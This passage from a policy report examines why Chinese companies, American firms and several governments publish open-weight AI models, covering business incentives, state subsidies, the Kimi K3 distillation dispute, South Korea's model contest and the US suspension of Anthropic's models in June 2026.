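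That margin amounts to about $1.3 billion in one quarter. If the free Qwen models generated even 15% of it, that would cover the roughly $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate it costs to train a frontier open-weight model. Experiments and salaries add to the cost, but the strategy could plausibly pay for itself.

It is much harder to show that giving a model away does pay. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of the 2025 growth to developers who build on free Qwen models and rent Alibaba's computers to run them. The revenue figures don't separate these customers from those who rent chips or pay for closed models, and cloud revenue would probably have grown quickly anyway while demand for AI was rising everywhere. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that stronger models make the company's other cloud offerings more attractive, according to National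 CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, but that applies just as well to closed models. Meanwhile, EconoTimes reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the latest quarter and pushed its free cash flow, the money left after investment, further below zero.

### Nvidia

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, so it gains from open models on any cloud that uses its chips. Lerner and Tirole made the same argument about Intel, which they expected to earn more if Linux, which is free, replaced Windows on PCs. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, and in July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a possible American ban on Chinese ones. Forlini suggests that Nvidia also favors open models because they spread the demand for chips over many smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers but are trying to depend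 on Nvidia less, partly by designing their own chips, which most smaller companies could not do.

Adding a chip maker to the example shows why such companies might still spend too little on open models. With three separate sellers, each charges 3 and earns 9. If the model becomes free, the chip maker and the cloud seller each charge 4 and earn 16, so each gains 7. If providing the free model costs 8, neither would fund it alone, although together they would gain 14. Nvidia may still find the expense worthwhile because it is so much larger than most of its customers, but it also benefits from the models that Alibaba and DeepSeek pay to train.

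### Meta

Meta had no cloud business like Alibaba's to support when it opened its Llama models. Habibi quotes its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying in 2023 that Meta would build generative AI into all its products and did not expect Llama to bring in much revenue soon. Meta could have built a closed model into its products just as easily, and Habibi suggests that it released the weights to benefit from outside research. After Meta released the first Llama, language-model researchers became measurably more active. A company with many possible uses for AI can gain more from faster progress than it loses in sales. Habibi reasons that a small company has too few uses to benefit much, while one that dominated the applications would hardly need outside help.

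This benefit is less secure than Alibaba's hosting fees, because competitors can read the same research. Xu and colleagues report that in April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, through its own apps and a programming interface, without publishing the weights. The change fits Lerner and Tirole's second condition if Meta had come to expect more from selling access than from outside research, but concerns about safety or about competitors copying the model could also explain the decision. Three months later, Meta signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. A company can keep its best model closed and still want others to publish theirs, because it gains from their research whether or not it publishes its own model.

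### How this differs from predatory pricing

In the example, the cloud seller's profit rises as soon as the model is free, whether or not the closed developer leaves the market. The cloud seller also has no need to raise the model's price later, because it earns more for as long as the model stays free. Even the release that needs a subsidy leaves the country ahead while the foreign developer is still in business. This differs from predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its rivals give up and then raises its prices to recover the losses. American developers could still complain that free Chinese models are predatory pricing, because a free model hurts rivals in a similar way, and the closed developer in the example loses everything it earned.

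Raising the price later would also be difficult. Lerner and Tirole noted that releasing code can reassure users that nobody will ever withdraw it, and the same is true of weights. If Alibaba started charging for a model it had already published, customers could keep their copies or move to another host. Alibaba could instead keep its next model closed and hope that customers who relied on its cloud would pay for access. That would be closer to predatory pricing, and it would work only if those customers had no open model of similar quality to switch to.

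## Why do Chinese firms publish their models, and what does the state add?

Chinese firms seem to publish their models mostly because of competition between companies. Alibaba can recover the cost of a free model through its cloud business, but DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their flagship models even though, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, they have no cloud of their own. The state's role appears smaller. It has praised open source since 2017, made models cheaper to build, and welcomed open releases once they had succeeded.

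### What the plans say about open source

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan for AI in 2017. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it championed "open source" and "open" collaboration as a way to combine the strengths of universities, companies and government. This was years before the current large language models, when open source mainly meant shared code. According to Luong, the success of Google's and Facebook's shared AI code inspired Chinese companies to launch similar projects around the same time, such as Baidu's Apollo, a software platform for self-driving cars.

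The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, encouraged companies to open up their source code and hardware designs. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" initiative set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. According to Luong, it also made open-source AI a priority and encouraged universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when judging academic performance. Luong finds the same support in the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, but quotes only passages about developing and using models. The draft calls for efforts to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" and to improve models by using them in "high-value scenarios."

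American sanctions explain part of this interest. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of notes by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues from Shanghai's annual AI conference, recounts that the US sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Within weeks, Xi Jinping told leading scientists that China could not get core technologies such as chips by buying or begging for them. Officials decided that China should make the most important technologies at home while still learning from abroad, and open source suits both aims.

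Meinhardt and colleagues describe the wording of these policies as diverse and often vague. The policies present open source to officials and academics as good for the country, but they don't instruct companies to give away their best models.

### What the state pays for

Most of the amounts below come from Kotasthane and colleagues and from Luong. The DeepSeek figure comes from *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports funding details that The Information obtained.

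| Support | Reported size |
|---|---|
| Vouchers for computing power | Provincial governments cover 20–50% of the cloud costs of training a model |
| Cheap electricity | Up to 50% off cloud providers' bills in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia |
| Investment in chips | $47.5 billion raised in 2024 for the third round of a national chip fund, and over $150 billion of state-led investment since 2014 |
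| Shares in DeepSeek | About 28 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) in the October 2026 round |
| Local funding for open-source AI | "Millions" from governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou |
| Subsidised use | Help with the cost of access to hosted models and of model licences, with no published total |
| Public datasets | A national data registry and state-funded open datasets such as FlagData, with no published total |

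Most of this support would help a developer of closed models just as much. A voucher makes training cheaper whether or not the developer releases the weights, and a chip factory can supply either kind of developer. Only the local funding is specifically for open-source AI, and it is among the smallest items. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise conclude that the state has mainly created good conditions for developers and rarely subsidised open-weight models directly.

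Some of the support has also had little effect so far. Luong notes that data centres in the three provinces with cheap power were running at only 20–30% of capacity. Companies told Graylin and colleagues that the most valuable local help was often access to city and provincial leaders. Superiors judge these leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, so the leaders have good reason to attract an AI company whether or not it publishes its weights.

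State money reached DeepSeek late. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into its first funding round of more than 50 billion, according to an investor list translated by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion himself. State investors' share rose from 2% in that round to about 27% in October.

Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek needed revenue because "the government won't give me a single cent," according to a leaked transcript translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* argues that Liang probably meant to assure investors that DeepSeek would be careful with its money. The remark was also nearly true that spring, and even the state money that came later was in exchange for shares, not a gift.

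Much of what we know about Liang's current views comes from this transcript. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it when it spread in July. But two months earlier, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the same main message about open source, which makes at least that part of the transcript more credible.

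### Customers, staff and trust

Liang has given much the same reasons for openness since 2024, when he said in an interview that "moats created by closed source are temporary" because competitors catch up anyway. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a company loses little by publishing and that "Giving back is an honor, and it attracts talent." In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could still make money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

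DeepSeek earns nothing when a company downloads R1 and runs it, so ChinaTalk infers that its business revenue comes from customers who pay to use the models on DeepSeek's servers. Many companies lack the powerful machines that such large models need. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that its servers could bring in $562,027 a day, more than six times what they cost to run. The calculation assumed that DeepSeek charged R1's full price for every request, but its own app was free, so actual revenue was lower. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) translates Liang as saying that DeepSeek now sets its prices to recover the cost of new equipment in about ten months.

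Yang Zhilin of Moonshot changed course on publishing models. In March 2024, he said that only laggards would publish a leading model and predicted that closed models would end up better because they attract more talent and capital. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, and a month later Yang told an interviewer that the release was a matter of both belief and market strategy. He didn't think that publishing the weights helped Moonshot improve its base model, but it did help the company find customers. For example, a start-up that wanted to build a legal assistant could train one on top of K2 with its own tools.

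Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but later changed course too. In an interview quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), its director of product, Li Zixuan, said R1 showed the company's leaders that a developer could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access. Li added that a Chinese company had little chance in the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API."

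An American company that runs Z.ai's model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China, and Z.ai can't cut it off. This helps explain why Chinese developers publish models that their American competitors would keep closed. OpenAI doesn't need to publish its weights to win an American bank's trust. Z.ai had a practical need to earn that trust, because the US government had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

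Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and that demand from abroad now drives their growth. Li's account is one manager's explanation after the fact, but it fits the market his company was in.

### Low costs and plentiful capital

A firm can more easily give away a model that was cheap to make. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that R1 had cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, so that sum covers 147,000 chip-hours, or about twelve days on 512 chips.

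The training was this short because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which could already write and program, and trained it further to reason step by step. Calculated the same way, V3's final training run had cost about $5.6 million, nineteen times as much. Neither figure includes salaries, chip purchases or earlier experiments. Building R1 without an existing model would have cost far more than $294,000.

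Chinese developers seem to spend much less than American ones. Kotasthane and colleagues quote an estimate by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training, for models that are 90–95% as capable. Part of the saving comes from openness, because each laboratory can build on the others' releases. But Liang told investors that labelling high-quality training data costs as much in China as in the United States, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing it.

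Low costs and plentiful capital make a release affordable, but they don't explain why a company would publish its model instead of keeping the weights private and selling access. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that capital controls keep Chinese households' savings in state-owned banks, which gives the government cheap money for favoured industries and leads to too many competitors. By early 2026 companies had registered 820 language models with the Chinese internet regulator, and Kotasthane and colleagues think the resulting price war made open release almost necessary for survival.

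Crowding does give firms a motive to publish, because few people will pay for a closed model when dozens of others are better. Cheap money is a less convincing explanation. Luong cites an estimate that China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion, still far below the American total. DeepSeek, whose release changed the other companies' minds, was funded by a hedge fund.

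### The dispute over Kimi K3

Some American officials think Chinese developers save money by copying. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. In blind tests by developers, K3 beat every rival at writing the visible parts of websites, according to Cheung and Wang. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models.

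Kotasthane and colleagues cite reports that K3 identified itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, when users asked what it was. They also note that an earlier Moonshot model, K2, resembled Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 more closely in how it carried out tasks than some of Anthropic's own models resembled each other.

Both are suggestive but not conclusive. The internet contains many conversations with Claude, and a model can learn the name from them without anyone intending it. The similarity concerns K2, so it is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained K3. Models can also behave alike because their developers used similar data or methods. Records of large numbers of requests from accounts linked to Moonshot would be stronger evidence. Microsoft's security team reportedly found such a pattern in DeepSeek's case, with accounts drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI.

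China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry said that the Americans had no actual evidence and had ignored how soon Chinese models followed American ones. Its point was presumably that the short gap left little time for copying. But a short gap doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can collect answers from several earlier models over many months.

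The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it cited large multinationals that consider the technique common in the industry. CSET notes that the ministry was denying that Chinese companies had done this while arguing that companies in both countries do it. If distillation is as common as the ministry says, it would be surprising if Chinese developers didn't use it.

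If Kratsios is right, American companies unwillingly paid for part of K3's development. That would help explain how Moonshot could afford to give the model away, but Moonshot could also have kept a distilled model closed.

### Hurting rivals, selling infrastructure and gaining prestige

Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Chinese open models are also an attack on American developers, which need to charge high prices to fund their next models. Liang's remarks to investors partly support this. He predicted that "those who take more will be defeated by those who take less," and expected Chinese companies to challenge OpenAI because they would accept lower profits.

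However, a weaker OpenAI would benefit all its competitors, and Moonshot would get only a small share. Moonshot has more to gain from low prices that bring customers to its own servers. In January 2026, its Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and got the same score on a widely used index of ability. A government that counts the gains to all Chinese companies has more reason than any one of them to want American developers weakened. No document or official statement described here shows that Beijing arranged the releases for this purpose.

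Infrastructure could also link the companies' interests to the state's. Free models benefit cloud companies, and Kotasthane and colleagues extend this reasoning to energy and hardware. More use of AI raises demand for electricity, and China controls over 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. The link is direct for Alibaba's cloud business but very loose for solar panels. Moonshot doesn't sell them, and a free Chinese model may run on Nvidia chips in an American data centre that would use about as much power running an American model.

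Prestige can help explain why the state kept supporting open releases after DeepSeek published R1, but not why DeepSeek published it. R1's release wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of technology stocks and showed that a Chinese laboratory could compete near the frontier. Kotasthane and colleagues think that the model's worldwide reception persuaded the government to support open models and put off restricting them. In the summer of 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting that China's innovation was "open and open-source."

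Prestige also helps young companies raise money. Luong points out that widely downloaded models helped Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, attract engineers and investors. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their price doubled on the first day.

### Does a shortage of chips explain openness?

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. In May 2026 Liang gave investors a figure of 5%, but accounts differ on what it measures. Cheung and Wang report that he put China's computing power at 5% of America's, which left China two years behind. In Zhang's account, he said DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about 5% of their computing power, and was 12 to 18 months behind them. There is little doubt about the shortage of computing power, since Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford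 to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

A chip shortage could encourage openness in two ways. A popular model needs many chips to answer its users, and a developer that lacks them can publish the weights and let other companies run the model. Publishing might also compensate for weak hardware by getting outsiders to work on the software. Cheung and Wang argue that because China cannot amass hardware as the United States does, it releases its models and lets developers around the world improve them.

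Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that developers publish their models because they lack the computing power to serve users themselves. They say Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity and older chips are good enough for inference. They also point to Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China and publishes the most models, while smaller companies with fewer chips often tried to keep their models closed. Meta, which faced no export controls, also published its Llama models.

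Alibaba rents out computers, which gives it a reason to publish its models that is unrelated to any shortage, so we can infer little from its behaviour about whether a shortage matters to DeepSeek. The spare capacity may also be in the wrong places or consist of the wrong chips. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips by the time of the transcript, but most had arrived in the previous two months.

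The timing of the companies' decisions is better evidence. Z.ai and Moonshot were also short of chips in 2024, but they kept their main models closed that year. The difference in 2025 was the example of R1. The shortage probably makes openness more attractive to small laboratories, but it was not enough to make these two publish.

### Helping Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. A Chinese chipmaker needs its own software and has to show that popular models run well on it. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights make this easier, because any chipmaker can download a model and adapt its products to it. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues saw hardware from Huawei and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and Biren labelled as ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Huawei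 could probably arrange private access to a closed model, but a smaller chipmaker might not be able to, so open weights are worth more to smaller firms.

Besides publishing its weights, DeepSeek supports the Chinese hardware industry. Liang said that DeepSeek had written TileLang, a programming tool that makes it less dependent on CUDA, and that its engineers were working closely with Huawei. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. Liang said that DeepSeek was buying them mainly to support the domestic industry, since it could get some foreign chips that didn't comply with the export rules. This is the closest any of the founders comes to giving a national goal as a reason for a business decision, though the decision was about buying chips, not publishing weights.

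The export controls have helped Huawei more directly than openness has. Liang admitted that Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's if he could buy Nvidia's, and reckoned that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Graylin and colleagues write that frontier training still relies largely on foreign chips that developers reach through partners abroad, although Z.ai has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. They expect Moonshot to keep its main training on Nvidia hardware as long as it can get enough. The help to chipmakers is real and gives the state a good reason to favour open weights, but few laboratories seem to publish for that purpose.

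### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong's congressional staff paper, *Two Loops*, makes the most ambitious case for a national strategy. Luong argues that open models improve through two feedback loops that strengthen each other. In the digital loop, developers download Chinese models, adapt them and share the results, which leads to better models and more users. In the physical loop, factories and robots use the models and generate data that developers couldn't collect from the internet. Developers then use this data to improve the models.

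A factory can fine-tune a small open model to spot faulty parts at little cost, without needing a frontier model or the most advanced chips. Export controls restrict the chips used to train large models, so they would do little to slow this kind of use. Luong therefore warns that the United States may be trying to control the wrong part of the competition.

Kotasthane and colleagues say Luong's paper concludes that openness is a "coherent doctrine" rather than a second-best response to export controls. But Luong leaves that question open in the introduction.

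There is some evidence for the digital loop. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to describe videos, and in late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Alibaba could learn from ByteDance's model because it was published too, but Qwen did not automatically gain the improvements. Yang's remark that publishing K2 did not help Moonshot improve its base model counts against the digital loop, especially since he had every reason to say the opposite. Sharing methods probably helps Chinese laboratories more than sharing derivative models does.

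A more basic problem with the physical loop is that the developer doesn't see the data when a factory runs a downloaded model on its own machines. The factory can use its data to improve its own copy, but Alibaba can train the next Qwen on that data only if the factory hands it over. Some users do send information back. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Chinese state media reports that local governments using DeepSeek's models stay in touch with its engineers about improvements. But that requires an arrangement between the two sides, which a company could also make for a closed model.

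Luong's own paper contains other evidence against the thesis. Strict rules on personal data limit sharing between companies, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered." In a factory in Guangdong, AI using data from high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that factory data can be useful, but Luong doesn't say whether the factory used an open-weight model.

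The loops have also not yet given China an obvious lead in use. American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbots' websites in August 2025. That figure understates the use of open models, because it excludes those that companies run inside their own products. Still, the argument is better as a forecast of what China could gain than as an explanation of why its companies publish.

### The companies that held back

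If a national plan had driven the releases, the companies should have moved together, and they did not.

| Company | Main models in 2024 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open | Open |
| Alibaba | Mostly open | Mostly open, but Qwen 3 Max closed |
| Moonshot | Closed | Open from July 2025 |
| Z.ai | Closed | Open |
| Baidu | Closed | Ernie 4.5 open from June 2025 |
| ByteDance | Closed | Closed |

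Four of these six companies kept their main models closed in 2024, seven years after the State Council's plan. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models. Three of the four began publishing their main models within months of R1's release, which suggests they were responding to a competitor's success. ByteDance, the fourth, publishes smaller models, such as the one for describing videos, but still keeps its main Doubao models closed, apparently without penalty.

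Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release all the weights, while its managers cared more about revenue from hosted access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer. It also suggests that Beijing had not already decided whether Alibaba should release the weights.

Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models and that Alibaba's closed releases were a business decision. They were speaking to foreign visitors at a conference that Xi had opened, so they may not have said everything they knew, and officials were reportedly discussing restrictions at the time. Still, their account is consistent with how the companies acted.

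State support can work against the reasons for publishing. Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put foreign customers off. Z.ai published its models partly to overcome such distrust. DeepSeek has now accepted billions of yuan from state investors, so some of the foreign users it won with open weights may trust it less.

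## Why do other governments fund open models?

Outside China, government money for open models mostly goes to sovereign models, which governments want under national control so that no foreign supplier can cut off their access. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government projects meant to reduce this dependence. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. About a third develop or adapt models, and most of the others build data centres, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the CNAS index behind the count.

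These governments usually commit money, data or computing power before a model is built, so "state-sponsored" describes their models better than it describes DeepSeek's R1.

### The main programmes

| Programme | Funder, and budget where known | Computing power | Model size (weights) | Licence | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (UAE) | Abu Dhabi's government | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in 2023 | 180 billion in 2023, much smaller since | The developer's own, for the largest model | Among the best open models in 2023, far behind now |
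| K2 Think (UAE) | A state university and the company G42 | Runs on chips from the American firm Cerebras | 32 billion, later 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Far behind |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Far behind |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million | Time on public supercomputers | Project under way since 2025 | Open-source release planned | Far smaller budget than frontier developers |
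| National contest (South Korea) | Science ministry, about $350 million | About 3,000 Nvidia H100s or equivalent in the first round | Up to 688 billion | Apache 2.0 for SK Telecom's first model | Best entry beat American open models, but not Chinese ones |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | National AI programme | Not published | 27 billion in the latest version | Open weights | Behind an unaltered Google model on regional languages |
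| Genesis-Science-1 (US) | Energy Department and the company Arcee AI | Arcee supplies it | About a trillion, planned | Open weights promised | Not yet known |

The budgets aren't directly comparable because Korea's pays for a whole contest, while OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million is shared among 20 universities, companies and other organisations and doesn't cover supercomputer time. That sum is only about a fifth of what Kotasthane and colleagues estimate it costs to train one frontier open-weight model.

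The UAE started early. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, published its largest Falcon model in September 2023. Two years later, a state university released K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Its developers said it matched far larger models at mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich found some of the test questions in its training data. In January 2026, the university published a 70-billion-parameter version built on its own base model.

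Two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025. It is one of the few models in this report that are open-source in the strict sense. Its developers released the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages.

India has 11 projects in CNAS's index, more than any other country. Its $1.1 billion IndiaAI Mission supports Sarvam AI's 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government spending, but CNAS warns that these totals mix early promises with money already spent.

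### South Korea's contest

South Korea has the most demanding programme, which *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes as a tournament. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and helped them with computing power, data and hiring. About every six months, it drops the weakest team and gives that team's resources to the others. Teams have to publish what they build.

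In the first round, the ministry disqualified the internet company Naver for using parts of Qwen to process images and sound. Naver said it could replace those parts with its own at any time. The rules had been unclear. The ministry decided only after the teams had submitted their models that teams could copy foreign designs but had to train every component themselves.

SK Telecom's A.X K1 is an example of what this rule permits. The model uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published in 2024, but SK Telecom trained all 519 billion weights itself. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, according to CNAS. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training, the run would have cost roughly $4–5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3. Newer chips like the H200 rent for more, but published Chinese methods have made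 a national model much more affordable.

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people. Kan and colleagues were baffled because Motif's model had scored higher than the best American open models on a widely used index of ability. They estimate that developing the model took only about $15 million of computing power, including experiments.

The scores explain why Motif lost, but they don't fully justify the result. 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, reports that the best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert review and 5 in user tests. Motif did best on benchmarks but came last in the other two categories, where it lost more points than it could have gained on benchmarks. The user tests weren't blind, which may have helped famous companies such as LG. But developers can also tune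 a model to do well on benchmarks, and a ministry that wants people to use the winner has good reason to ask users.

The choice of benchmark also changes how good the Korean models look. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on a Korean government benchmark but only 9.48 out of 25 on the international one, where Motif scored highest with 11.9 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The ministry will choose two of them in early 2027 and also wants to develop a top-tier model, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026).

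### The United States

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models. It argued that they could gain geostrategic value by becoming global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and mainly proposed giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power.

Direct federal funding followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation committed $75 million over five years to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Nvidia added $77 million. The institute publishes the training data and code of its Olmo models as well as the weights. The federal share averages $15 million a year, about what Motif spent on computing power for one model.

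On August 7, 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme to produce open-weight models for science. The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is meant to help with materials, fusion, biology and other fields.

The department's partner, Arcee AI, is a small American company that had built a 400-billion-weight model for about $20 million, according to Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026). Arcee has obtained the computing power and trains the model, while the department's scientists choose problems, provide data and test the results, according to the company's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Neither announcement states the value of the department's contribution, so the arrangement looks closer to subsidising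 a developer's inputs than to paying for the model. Arcee promised to publish the weights before the end of 2026 and had apparently not done so by early December.

The U.S. Department of Energy also asked universities, laboratories and companies for scientific text, code and tasks. Contributors set the terms for using their material, so the department may not be able to publish all the training data. In that case, Genesis-Science-1 would be open-weight but not open-source.

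Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the wider mission. This figure covers 278 research projects and does not measure support for open models. Some of the money may not be new, although the mission's director, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

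Support for open models is also uneven across the government. The White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical areas, and divides one of them, AI and autonomy, into 12 subfields. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the strategy never mentions open weights. The omission may mean little, because openness is a way of releasing a model, not a separate technology, and the strategy describes its lists as incomplete. But officials who considered open models essential to national security would probably have mentioned them in its 24 pages.

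### Reasons to pay, and reasons to publish

Governments most often say they fund open models to control their supply of AI. That explains why a government would want to hold a model's weights, but not why it would release them to everyone else. South Korea, for example, could have trained a model and kept it on government servers.

Publishing makes more sense if the government also wants to help domestic industry, because every company in the country can then use the model. Korea's ministry says it wants the contest to strengthen the country's AI industry as a whole, and publication lets the losing teams contribute to that too. Motif was eliminated, but Korean companies can still build on its model.

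Language coverage is a common reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. Singapore's SEA-LION is meant to serve South-East Asian languages. The Taiwanese blogger iamhlb, in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, reports July 2026 results from Singapore's own test of these languages. The original Qwen model scored 67.25, and the Singaporean team raised this to 72.69 with further training. But Google's Gemma 4, a slightly larger model without that training, scored 75.16. On this test, Singapore would have done better to use Gemma, with or without further training. Iamhlb argues that Singapore keeps its data, its tests and an experienced team whichever base model it uses, and SEA-LION has already moved from Gemma to Qwen without losing them. The case is stronger for languages that large companies neglect, such as Romansh in Switzerland.

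The clearest reason for open weights is scientific use. A laboratory may have to retrain a model for a narrow field, run it beside sensitive data, and keep the same version for years so that others can repeat its work. A hosted model that changes every few months is unsuitable for these purposes. The American government also has scientific data to offer companies in return for their expertise. DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) cites a White House report acknowledging that a few companies hold most of the skill in building frontier models, while government laboratories hold much of the best scientific data.

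Prestige is harder to separate from the other motives because few officials admit to seeking it. South Korea openly wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and the Korean press calls the contest's future winners the "national team" of AI. An open release helps because foreigners can test the model themselves. But the ministry's decision to eliminate Motif shows that it cared about more than rankings.

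Arcee praises the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, but argues that a bank or national laboratory also has to consider who trained a model and which country's laws apply to that company. It says that restricting foreign models helps only "at the margins", and that the lasting answer is to build better American ones. Arcee sells such models, so it has an interest in this argument. But American institutions that need open weights do have few strong domestic options, as Motif's lead over American open models suggests.

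### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the order followed a demonstration that carefully worded requests could get past Fable's safeguards. A limited group of American agencies and security partners regained access to Mythos on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

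Washington had long restricted exports of AI chips, and it was now restricting exports of the models themselves (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that other people can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A European Commission spokesman called the US order another illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty (New Space Economy, 2026).

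The practical harm was probably small. Shamir points out that a comparable OpenAI model was still available and that open models were only months behind. But governments had worried for years that the United States might cut off a service, and they now had their first example in AI. Fortune (2026) described open models as a possible alternative for governments that want sovereign AI.

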